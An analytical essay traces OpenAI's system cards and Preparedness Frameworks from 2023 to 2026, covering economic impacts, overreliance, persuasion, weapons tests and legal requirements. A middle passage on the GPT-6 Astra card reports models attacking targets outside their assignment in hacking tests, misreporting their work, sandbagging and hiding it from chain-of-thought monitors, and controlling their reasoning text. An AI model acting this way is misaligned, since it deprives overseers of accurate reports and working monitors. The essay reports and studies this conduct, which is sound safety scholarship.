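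Be My Eyes responded much as the GPT-4 card had recommended to developers. It told users not to rely on the app for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street, and never to let it replace a white cane or a guide dog. Users could also switch immediately to a human volunteer. This is a better account of how to limit overreliance than anything in the 2023 section, but OpenAI put it under lessons from early access, so a search for the overreliance heading would miss it. It also covers only one organisation's product, and OpenAI described no equivalent measures for ChatGPT, where most people would use the model.

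OpenAI also had evidence from ordinary use, which had been scarce in March. More than a thousand testers tried GPT-4V over three months, and the company analysed samples of their traffic from July and August for attempts to identify people, requests for medical advice and attempts to solve CAPTCHAs. The card does not report whether testers checked the answers they got, though OpenAI could have used the same access to study this. Most of the card's figures are refusal rates. For example, after further training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in internal tests.

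OpenAI did raise questions about society in the conclusion of the GPT-4V system card. It asked whether models should identify public figures from photographs, whether they should infer a person's gender, race or emotions, and whether blind users should have special consideration. These questions concern how a model should behave, whereas the GPT-4 card's sections on jobs and racing between AI developers had covered how releasing the model might affect wider society.

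### The first Preparedness Framework

For the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) wrote an update in October 2023 on its July commitments, describing a new policy it was developing. It published the first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (OpenAI, 2023), on 18 December. The framework concerned catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people.

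OpenAI chose four categories to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each one, both before and after adding safeguards, and the worst rating would set the model's overall risk. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing one only if it scored high or below after safeguards.

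| Category | Medium: OpenAI may release | High: OpenAI may not release |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time for key tasks | Finds and develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan |
| CBRN | Gives experts meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or lets anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a known one |
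| Persuasion | Writes as persuasively as a typical human author, for example of a newspaper opinion piece | Matches someone able to change opinion across a whole country |
| Model autonomy | Reliably completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards improving itself |

To rate a model's risk before safeguards, OpenAI planned to test the most dangerous version it could make, including copies trained for a particular misuse, and then repeat the tests with the safeguards in place. If a new model was rated high for persuasion, for instance, staff would have to add safeguards and show that the rating had fallen to medium before launch. Limiting access to trusted users could count as a safeguard. An internal Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence, the chief executive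 or a deputy would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

Under the new framework, some risks could prevent a model's release, which no section of the GPT-4 card could do. Of the five topics, only unconventional weapons fully qualified. OpenAI included a template scorecard whose sample tests closely resemble the 2023 comparison with search engines. In one, undergraduates with some biology coursework try to write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine plus GPT. This would be the trial with relative beginners that the GPT-4 card lacked. The suggested measures were accuracy, completeness and innovation, but not time saved, which had been the main finding in 2023.

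The other four fared as follows:

- **Conventional weapons** (the other half of the weapons topic) and **privacy** had no category.
- **Overreliance** had none either. The persuasion category comes closest, and one sample test involves long conversations with a digital "friend". But it would measure changes in political belief, and a user can depend heavily on a model that never changes their mind about anything.
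- **Acceleration** split in two. OpenAI put AI research and development under model autonomy, because a model that could do such research by itself might set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. It left out the race between companies.
- **Economic impacts** had no category, although economic damage was half of the definition of catastrophe.

The last omission is the hardest to explain from the text, because mass unemployment could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would set off, and perhaps it did not see job loss as such a catastrophe. Also, no company can test for job loss before a launch. OpenAI admitted the list was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns" to add, but job loss was a known risk that it had written about nine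 months earlier.

OpenAI presented the framework as one part of its safety work and said it was handling problems such as bias, hallucination and misuse elsewhere. But a system of thresholds has no natural place for harms that affect many people mildly. OpenAI wrote that a model rated medium for persuasion could significantly aid biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams, and the framework allowed release at that rating.

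In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed the policy and said it exceeded expectations, but found it vague in several places and thought the critical thresholds were too high. OpenAI itself called the levels speculative. In April 2025 it replaced the scheme with a new *Preparedness Framework*, which has three tracked categories.

### The GPT-4o card

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August 2024, was the first of the main cards to apply the framework. It still has a chapter headed "Societal impacts", which suggests that the framework did not simply push the societal topics out. OpenAI described the card as consistent with its White House commitments and listed a discussion of societal impacts among the card's contents. OpenAI could have claimed an exemption, since by its own account GPT-4o only matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code,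 though it was better at other languages, images and sound.

The framework's results come first. GPT-4o rated low for cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy, and barely reached medium for persuasion, so OpenAI could release it. To test biological threats, the company randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse dangerous questions. This was a much better experiment than the one in the GPT-4 card. OpenAI tested persuasion with similar care. In a voice study of more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65% as much as human ones. The effects had nearly vanished a week later.

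The societal-impacts chapter opens with one long sentence listing what researchers had discussed, covering harms such as disinformation, environmental damage and loss of control, then benefits in healthcare and energy, and finally "large-scale transformations". Two topics from the GPT-4 card appear under that last phrase. The first, economic impacts, gets two words and three references: an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the paper "GPTs are GPTs", and a framework from other researchers for evaluating the safety of generative AI. All three date from 2023, before GPT-4o existed. The second is the "acceleration of science and the resulting technological progress". Acceleration meant a race in the GPT-4 card, but here it means faster discovery, which OpenAI treats mainly as an opportunity, with a brief reminder that some inventions have harmful uses.

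The rest of the chapter consists of four case studies. Only the one on anthropomorphization (treating the model as if it were human) and emotional reliance is mainly about how the model might change its users.

For the health study, OpenAI ran 22 tests of clinical knowledge, and GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo on 21 of them. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4o scored 89.4%, compared with 78.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, and outperformed specialised medical models from Google. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests do not show whether a model is useful in real clinical work. The study does not discuss what patients might do with a wrong answer, although eleven months earlier OpenAI had judged GPT-4V unfit for any medical function after doctors found it inconsistent in reading scans. The study's only remark about the effect of the release itself is that GPT-4o was cheaper than its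 predecessor and therefore more widely available. This remark appears in the version of the card formatted as a paper but not in the version on OpenAI's website.

In the scientific study, expert red teamers found that GPT-4o could follow research-level quantum physics and use specialised software, but often misread complicated figures. OpenAI distinguished between helping scientists with routine work and removing the bottlenecks on discovery, which would matter far more to society. Its evidence, a handful of red teamers' observations, concerns routine work.

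For the fourth study, on underrepresented languages, OpenAI worked with outside researchers and fluent speakers to test GPT-4o in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. On translated school science questions, accuracy in Hausa rose from 26.1% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75.4% with GPT-4o, and the gap with English shrank from 54 percentage points to 19. (The accompanying text gives 6.1% and 71.4% for Hausa, but OpenAI's table lists those figures for Amharic.) OpenAI wrote that the pattern held for all five languages and for a second test, on avoiding common falsehoods, but its tables show otherwise. On the second test, the gap with English grew from 25 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 30 with GPT-4o for Yoruba, and from 14 to 17 for Swahili. Scores in both languages improved, but English scores improved more.

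This was a real contribution to fairness, the societal risk that the White House text had singled out. An outsider can also check the case study's numbers and find the mistake, which was not possible with the essays of 2023. But the GPT-4o chapter is narrower than the GPT-4 card, which had dealt with the effects of the launch. Most of the chapter is about how well the model performs, and the reader has to work out the consequences for society.

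OpenAI was also well placed to write a broader discussion. It had released GPT-4o's text output before it published the card, so it had some experience of public use to draw on. Tyna Eloundou, one of the people it had credited with evaluating GPT-4's economic impact, contributed to the card. But the card has no findings on how people were using GPT-4o at work.

In 2023 OpenAI put economic impact first among its research requests and promised studies of its own. The conclusion of the GPT-4o card lists other priorities first, including adversarial robustness, anthropomorphism, scientific uses and dangerous capabilities such as self-improvement. It then adds, "Beyond these areas, we encourage research about economic impacts of omni models", using OpenAI's term for models that combine text, sound and images. The card does not promise that OpenAI will do this research itself.

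## September 2024 to November 2026: cards organised around severe risks

In the GPT-4o card of August 2024, OpenAI put its ratings for severe risks first and kept a chapter on societal impacts at the back. The GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, had no such chapter. Most of it dealt with severe risks and with misbehaviour by the model itself.

The table compares the Astra card with OpenAI's cards from 2023 and 2024. "Section" means that OpenAI gave the topic its own section or case study, and "mention" means a passing remark.

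| Topic | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4V (September 2023) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconventional weapons | Section | Footnote | Test results, on biological threats | Section with test results, all biological |
| Conventional weapons | Footnote | Footnote | No section | No section, but tests on violent requests |
| Privacy | Section | Test results | Test results, on identifying speakers by voice | Mention |
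| Economic impacts | Section | No section | Mention | No section |
| Overreliance | Section | No section, but lessons from one app | Section, on emotional reliance | Test results, on emotional reliance |
| Racing between developers | Section | No section | No section | No section |

Astra began a new series of models, so these gaps count for more than gaps in a supplement would.

The privacy entry is based on one remark, that OpenAI filtered the training data partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI also tested whether the model leaks data while working for a user. The GPT-4 card described a different danger, that someone could use the model to identify a stranger.

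The overreliance entry needs a similar qualification, because the Astra card has scores for emotional reliance but none for how often people accept a wrong answer. The closest tests measure whether the model deserves trust. In one, OpenAI gave models coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims to have checked something they had not. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, misreported its work about four times as often as Astra. OpenAI says this matters because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, which is close to its 2023 concern about overreliance. In 2023 OpenAI treated hedging as one defence against overreliance, but the Astra card lists fewer excessive caveats as an improvement. This fits OpenAI's earlier suspicion that users stop noticing caveats.

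The card contains evidence relevant to economic impacts, but OpenAI collected it for another purpose. OpenAI tested the model in simulated offices with software for email, messaging, project management and sales, and counted the harmful outcomes. Without the policy that tells the model when to stop and ask for approval, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant trials, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not discuss what a more dependable office agent might mean for the people who now do that work.

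### What fills the newest cards

The contents list of the Astra card roughly shows where OpenAI now puts its effort. Pages 7 to 19 cover harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), health and hallucinations. A chapter on alignment, meaning whether the model keeps to what people have authorised, starts on page 20. A chapter on monitorability, meaning whether anyone could tell if it did not, starts on page 43, and the Preparedness chapter starts on page 71. The alignment and monitorability chapters, which together take up about fifty pages, grew out of "risky emergent behaviours", one of twelve topics in 2023.

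This is partly because the danger became less hypothetical. OpenAI designed some of the new tests after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved during difficult hacking exercises. For one test, OpenAI took the hardest problems in a set of such exercises and planted a second target in the surrounding system. Attacking this target was a shortcut to a solution but was outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running at maximum reasoning effort without production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and solved 1.3% of the problems honestly.

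OpenAI cautioned that a zero in one test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary, and outside testing supports this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked outside software suppliers, for instance by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted into a project. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute added that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so its behaviour in a real system might differ.

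The worst news in the card is in the monitorability chapter. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. This works only if the model cannot easily control what it writes there. To test this, OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters or to think about something other than the question. On reasoning of medium length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test and hide it, monitors that read only its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time on one set of questions and never on another. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch the model reliably if it tried to do this covertly.

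OpenAI remained candid about risk after the societal topics were dropped. Like the 2023 section on acceleration, the monitorability chapter describes a danger created by OpenAI's own release, and it includes far more data. However, it is about the model's behaviour rather than that of companies, which the 2023 section covered.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day for people who would not open the card, lists seven points that it calls the most important things to know about the release's safety: hacking ability, resistance to jailbreaks, better alignment, wider monitoring, reduced monitorability, safer conduct in browsers and offices, and better handling of high-risk conversations, including those with users under 18. Only the last is about how ordinary conversations affect the people having them.

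#### Weapons in the Astra card

Unconventional weapons are the one topic of the five on which OpenAI now publishes much more than it did in 2023. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It assumes that the hard part for a novice is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that nobody writes down, and it used four tests of that knowledge:

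| Test | Threshold, based on human experts | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 virology troubleshooting questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| 108 questions on errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| 60 questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

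OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above the threshold. The third exceeds it only because OpenAI treats every refusal as a correct answer. This is a cautious choice, because Astra refuses many of these questions and might have answered them correctly. But it also means that better refusal training can raise a danger score, and OpenAI acknowledged that safety training caused most of the large jumps in the adjusted scores. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests because models now do so well on them.

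The tests are clearly better than the GPT-4 card's comparison with search engines, which included almost no figures. They still measure the model's answers, not what a novice does with them. OpenAI refers to earlier laboratory studies with people and says further studies might change its conclusion.

Coverage has also narrowed from the four kinds of unconventional weapon in the GPT-4 card. In the Astra card, OpenAI wrote that it prioritises biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and that it uses them to represent the whole biological and chemical category. None of the capability tests in that category is about chemistry.

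#### The order of the chapters

Severe risks also moved towards the front of the cards. The GPT-5.2 supplement of December 2025 opened its results with "baseline" evaluations, among them disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, health and deception. The introduction to the GPT-5.4 Thinking card of March 2026 highlighted only one new feature, that this was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity. The GPT-5.6 card of July opened with the models' ratings. In the GPT-6.2 card of November, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's review, the Preparedness assessment came straight after the overview, followed by chapters on model safety and behaviour and then on alignment and monitorability.

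Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called that model's card "a light read" and said that Anthropic's cards have a lot that OpenAI's lack. He was comparing the cards in general, so his remark does not show that Anthropic's cover jobs or racing.

On the web page that collects its cards, OpenAI says they include "the risks we measure". That is a fair description of the newest cards, and the policy OpenAI adopted in April 2025 explains much of what it chooses to measure.

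### The April 2025 Preparedness Framework

OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Like the first, it sets out how to decide whether a model could cause severe harm, which OpenAI now defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The new version replaced the four risk levels of 2023 with two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

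OpenAI tracks three categories under this version: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a separate list of "research categories", which it studies without formal thresholds, and removed persuasion from the tracked list.

The framework also states something the 2023 version had left vague, namely what earns a risk a place on the list. There are five criteria:

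- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the model's capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could reach the scale in the definition.
- **Net new.** People could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available before frontier AI. OpenAI takes 2021 as its example of a cut-off.
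- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the harm happens, people feel it immediately, or no feasible measure can put it right.

Biological weapons meet all five fairly easily. A beginner who could make a dangerous virus would be a new kind of threat, the harm could be enormous and fast, and OpenAI can test a model's knowledge of virology before anyone outside the company uses it.

Mass unemployment fits the criteria less well, though it meets some of them. It is plausible, as OpenAI argued in the GPT-4 card. It could also be severe. If two million people each lost a job paying $60,000 a year and stayed out of work for two years, they would lose $240 billion in pay. Part of that sum is arguably a transfer, because employers and customers gain some of what workers lose, and the framework does not specify whether transfers count as damage. Whether the risk is new is also debatable, because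 machines have displaced workers for centuries, but there was no cheap substitute for a junior lawyer in 2021.

Job losses are harder to fit to the other two criteria. A test can show that a model drafts contracts as well as a lawyer does, but job losses also depend on how many law firms buy it, whether courts accept the work, and whether cheaper contracts lead clients to order more of them. The score therefore does not closely track the harm. Employers also shed jobs over months or years, which leaves time for retraining, unemployment insurance and tax changes, so a reader applying the criteria strictly would call the harm neither instantaneous nor beyond remedy.

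The last step is the weakest part of the case for leaving jobs out. Workers who lose long-held jobs in mass layoffs often earn less for many years afterwards, even when governments offer help. If AI took the new jobs as well as the old ones, retraining would not help much. Whether economic harm fails the fifth criterion therefore depends on a forecast about governments and labour markets, subjects on which OpenAI has no special authority.

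Loss of skill through overreliance fails the criteria more clearly. Doctors who let a model read scans could plausibly become worse at reading them, but measuring this would require testing the doctors before and after months of use, not just the model. The harm would reach the required scale only if a whole profession lost its skill and the model then failed everywhere at once. The effect is also not entirely new, since pilots and drivers were losing skills to automation before 2021. It develops slowly, and practice can restore much of the lost skill.

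The remaining topics fall outside the severe-risk categories for simpler reasons. Someone who uses a model to identify a stranger may ruin that person's life, which is terrible but far below the threshold for severe harm. Firearms were easy to obtain in many countries long before language models existed. A race between companies is not a capability of any model, so a capability test can't measure it.

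OpenAI's criteria are reasonable for their purpose, which is to identify the harms that a company could prevent by testing a model and withholding its release. They are a poor guide to how much other harms matter. Using the same list for system cards is a problem because the cards once had a wider purpose.

### The dispute over persuasion

Persuasion was the closest thing to a societal risk in the 2023 framework. The dispute over its removal is the nearest OpenAI's critics have come to debating the societal topics themselves. OpenAI had rated both o1 and GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating at which the old rules allowed a release.

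Under the framework, persuasion did not meet the criteria for a tracked category. OpenAI said its terms of service would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and that it would monitor how people used the models after release for signs of violations (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, *Fortune*).

An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment, thought this reasonable. He told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment, and a more amorphous and ambivalent category than help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack. The ability that would make a model good at propaganda can also be useful. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot got people to question conspiracy theories.

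His point about difficulty is only partly right. OpenAI had already tested persuasion in the voice study for the GPT-4o card and obtained clear numbers. But those numbers measured the short-lived effect of one clip or conversation. No pre-release study could easily show what would happen if a campaign used the model on millions of voters for months. Monitoring after release is better suited to finding such a campaign, but it cannot stop a launch.

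Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI and founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools to combat AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue ahead of society. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other policy institutes, objected that the change ignored context. She said persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to particular people, such as children, people who know little about AI, and those living under authoritarian governments.

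Radsch's objection also applies to harms other than persuasion. A threshold of thousands of deaths measures harm across the whole population, so a harm that falls heavily on a vulnerable group can stay below it indefinitely. OpenAI has since accepted a version of this point in practice by setting stricter rules and running separate tests for users under 18, but it did so in its ordinary safety work, outside the framework.

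Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, was more neutral. He suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue, or cover it under its existing usage rules. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that companies were taking risks off their lists just as models were getting closer to posing them. The sequence of ratings partly supports her concern, though a "medium" rating for human-like persuasion was always close to "high".

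Bogen also raised the problem that a company can publish no card at all, which a comparison of cards can miss. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in the same week as the new framework, saying it was not a frontier model. The White House commitments of 2023 had covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, so OpenAI could argue that it had broken no promise. Bogen said other developers had published reports months after release or not at all.

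Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the framework for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned versions of a model, but said he was happy overall to see an update that no law strictly required. Others argued about a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is relevant to concerns about racing between AI developers.

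### Social impact in other developers' reports

OpenAI's narrowing could reflect its own choices or a habit of the whole industry. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, offer the best evidence on the industry. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, along with 248 sources from after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 were by developers who had tested their own models alongside other people's. The team scored the material on seven dimensions:

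- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- differences in performance between groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

They found that developers' own reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. Outside evaluation can make up for poor developer reporting when a question can be investigated by anyone with access to the model, but not when only the developer has the facts, as with the sources of the training data, the cost of training and the treatment of moderators.

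The researchers also interviewed commercial and non-profit model developers to find out why. The developers said such disclosures get low priority unless they help a product win customers or satisfy a legal requirement. This is a more ordinary explanation than secrecy. A team with a launch date does the evaluations that customers or regulators expect, and a business buying an AI system is more likely to ask about security than about wages in its industry.

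For OpenAI's five topics, though, the study is mostly indirect evidence. Reuel and colleagues took their dimensions from an existing classification that separates a model's properties from its effects on people and society. They scored the properties and left out the effects, including trust, inequality, the concentration of authority and the wider effects on labour. The "labor" in their list means the pay and wellbeing of data workers, not the jobs a model might replace. Their privacy dimension covers a model leaking personal information memorised in training, not the identification of strangers that worried OpenAI in 2023. Neither overreliance nor racing is on the list. They also excluded joint reports with testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, which covered subjects outside their seven dimensions, such as biosecurity.

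Their reason for the exclusion is that developers can control and assess a model's properties without knowing how anyone will use it. This resembles OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be measurable, and has a similar result. Even researchers who set out to record neglected social impacts found economic change and misplaced trust too dependent on circumstances to score in a release report. OpenAI's omissions therefore look less peculiar to the company. This also suggests that asking companies for longer release reports would not bring these topics back unless somebody specified what to report.

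Some of the study's authors had worked on models or evaluations in the sample. The team disclosed this and applied the same procedure to all the material.

### What the law requires

If developers publish only what the law requires, its wording matters more than any voluntary promise. Two sets of rules now apply to OpenAI's largest models.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that gives basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report must state how far outside evaluators took part.

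SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. This excludes lost wages, which are not property damage, and the gradual loss of a profession's skills, which is not a single incident. Of the five topics, the law therefore covers only unconventional weapons, including nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI no longer tracks.

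OpenAI signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was finished in July 2025 and gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models agree to write a safety framework and a report on each model, and to send both to the EU's AI Office. They must publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning risks with a large-scale effect on the EU market.

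The code requires every signatory with an advanced model to assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were alarmed that a draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final text made assessing manipulation compulsory, three months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list. OpenAI therefore has to assess for European regulators a risk that its own framework no longer tracks, but it need not put the full assessment in a system card.

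Beyond the four, signatories must consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A developer could include mass unemployment, privacy or dependence on chatbots among these. The code leaves it to the developer to identify those risks, and any analysis would go to the AI Office before anyone else saw it. The AI Act itself adds one small public disclosure on privacy. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, and the official template includes a question on whether they trained the model on users' interactions with their services.

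## 2023 to 2026: economic impacts as a separate research programme

OpenAI has published far more about AI and work since 2023 than it put into the GPT-4 card, but parts of the card's approach may have been lost. In the card, published in March 2023 to accompany a particular model, OpenAI wrote about lost jobs, lower wages and inequality. A study of how people use ChatGPT can be good research without addressing those harms or accompanying a model release. For each publication, then, it matters whether the researchers measured harm or only use and ability, and whether OpenAI tied the work to a release.

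OpenAI has rarely cited this work in its system cards. It cited *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in the GPT-4o card of August 2024, which came out before the studies of 2025 and 2026. The GPT-6 Astra card has no economic section in which OpenAI could have cited those studies.

### Which jobs a language model could affect

"GPTs are GPTs", a 2023 paper by Eloundou and three colleagues, examined how much American work generative pre-trained transformers (GPTs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, could speed up. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI. The title is a pun, because economists also use "GPT" for a "general-purpose technology" such as printing or the steam engine.

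They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Raters sorted the work into three classes:

- **E0, no exposure:** a language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** someone using ChatGPT or a similar tool could do the task in half the time or less, with no loss of quality.
- **E2, exposure through software:** the model alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

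An occupation's main score is the share of its tasks in E1 plus half the share in E2. For interpreters and translators, the human raters put 76.5% of tasks in E1, and the main score was 82.4%. Those percentages fit a list of 17 tasks, with 13 in E1, two in E2 and two in E0.

By this measure, about 19% of American workers had jobs in which at least half the tasks were exposed, and about 80% had jobs in which at least a tenth were. The result depends heavily on software that mostly did not exist yet. Human raters put only 3% of workers in the first group when they considered a language model alone. The figure rose to as much as 49% when other generative models and surrounding tools were included. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, which fits the prediction about lawyers in the GPT-4 card.

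Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged their study's weak points. The raters were the authors and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, so they knew the models much better than the jobs. GPT-4 also rated every task, and its ratings matched the human ones 65.6% of the time on the main score. It rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, compared with 15 for the human raters. Barbers came out as fairly exposed because the method did not weight tasks by their importance to the job.

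The larger limit is the definition of exposure. A task counts as exposed if it could take half the time, and Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between technology that helps a worker and technology that replaces one. A translator who works twice as fast may earn more, or may find that the agency needs half as many translators. The paper therefore measures only what raters judged the technology capable of. It appeared within days of GPT-4's release but did not assess that model. The raters judged models like those then available through ChatGPT, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 family.

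### The economists change departments

When OpenAI published the GPT-4 card, the people who studied jobs worked closely with those who shaped system cards. Miles Brundage, whom the GPT-4 technical report credits with analysing overreliance, led OpenAI's Policy Research team and then its AGI Readiness team. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that these teams had started the company's external red teaming and driven its first several system cards. The economists were a sub-team of AGI Readiness under Pamela Mishkin, who co-wrote "GPTs are GPTs".

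Brundage left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team. The economists moved under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The remaining staff went to other teams, and some projects went to the Mission Alignment team, which Josh Achiam was building. Fortune (2024) treated the closure as a further sign that OpenAI's focus on safety was shifting. According to Calcalist, OpenAI later disbanded Mission Alignment too.

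OpenAI had already cut economics to two words and three references in the GPT-4o card two months before the reorganisation, when Mishkin's team still belonged to AGI Readiness. The reorganisation therefore does not explain the cut, but it may have made OpenAI less likely to restore the subject, because the economists no longer reported to the group that had written the cards.

Brundage gave several reasons for leaving OpenAI. He had found it hard to publish on everything he thought important because outsiders examined the company's output from so many angles. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable and had helped write several versions of them, but they had become too much for him. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He wanted to study AI's economic impact, among other subjects, from outside the company, and said he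 worried a lot about AI disrupting opportunities for people who desperately want work.

### What people ask, and what models can do

In September 2025, Chatterji's team published its first widely read study, "How People Use ChatGPT", a working paper by Chatterji, the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues inside and outside OpenAI. They used automated classifiers to sort a sample of conversations by topic, so no researcher had to read them. The paper estimated that around 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT by July 2025. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations.

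The review *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), on an economics blog, noted that the study's co-authors at OpenAI had privileged access to user data, and credited the team with explaining its privacy precautions in detail. That access is the study's great strength, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the work. The data came from consumer accounts, so the study missed the corporate systems through which an employer would be most likely to replace staff. The messages also show only that somebody asked for help. A manager who has ChatGPT draft a report may be saving an hour of their own time or using it for work an assistant used to do. The study covers ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022, across many models, so it is not tied to any one release.

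*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), published the same autumn by a team at OpenAI, is much closer to something that OpenAI could put in a system card. It tested whether models could produce the work that professionals are paid for. It covers 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. These are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as producing a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file from a set of reference documents. The average task would take an expert seven hours.

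For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1 from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy but weaker on presentation. Patwardhan and colleagues also wrote that models matched or beat the experts on "just over half the tasks", which is hard to reconcile with the best model's 47.6%.

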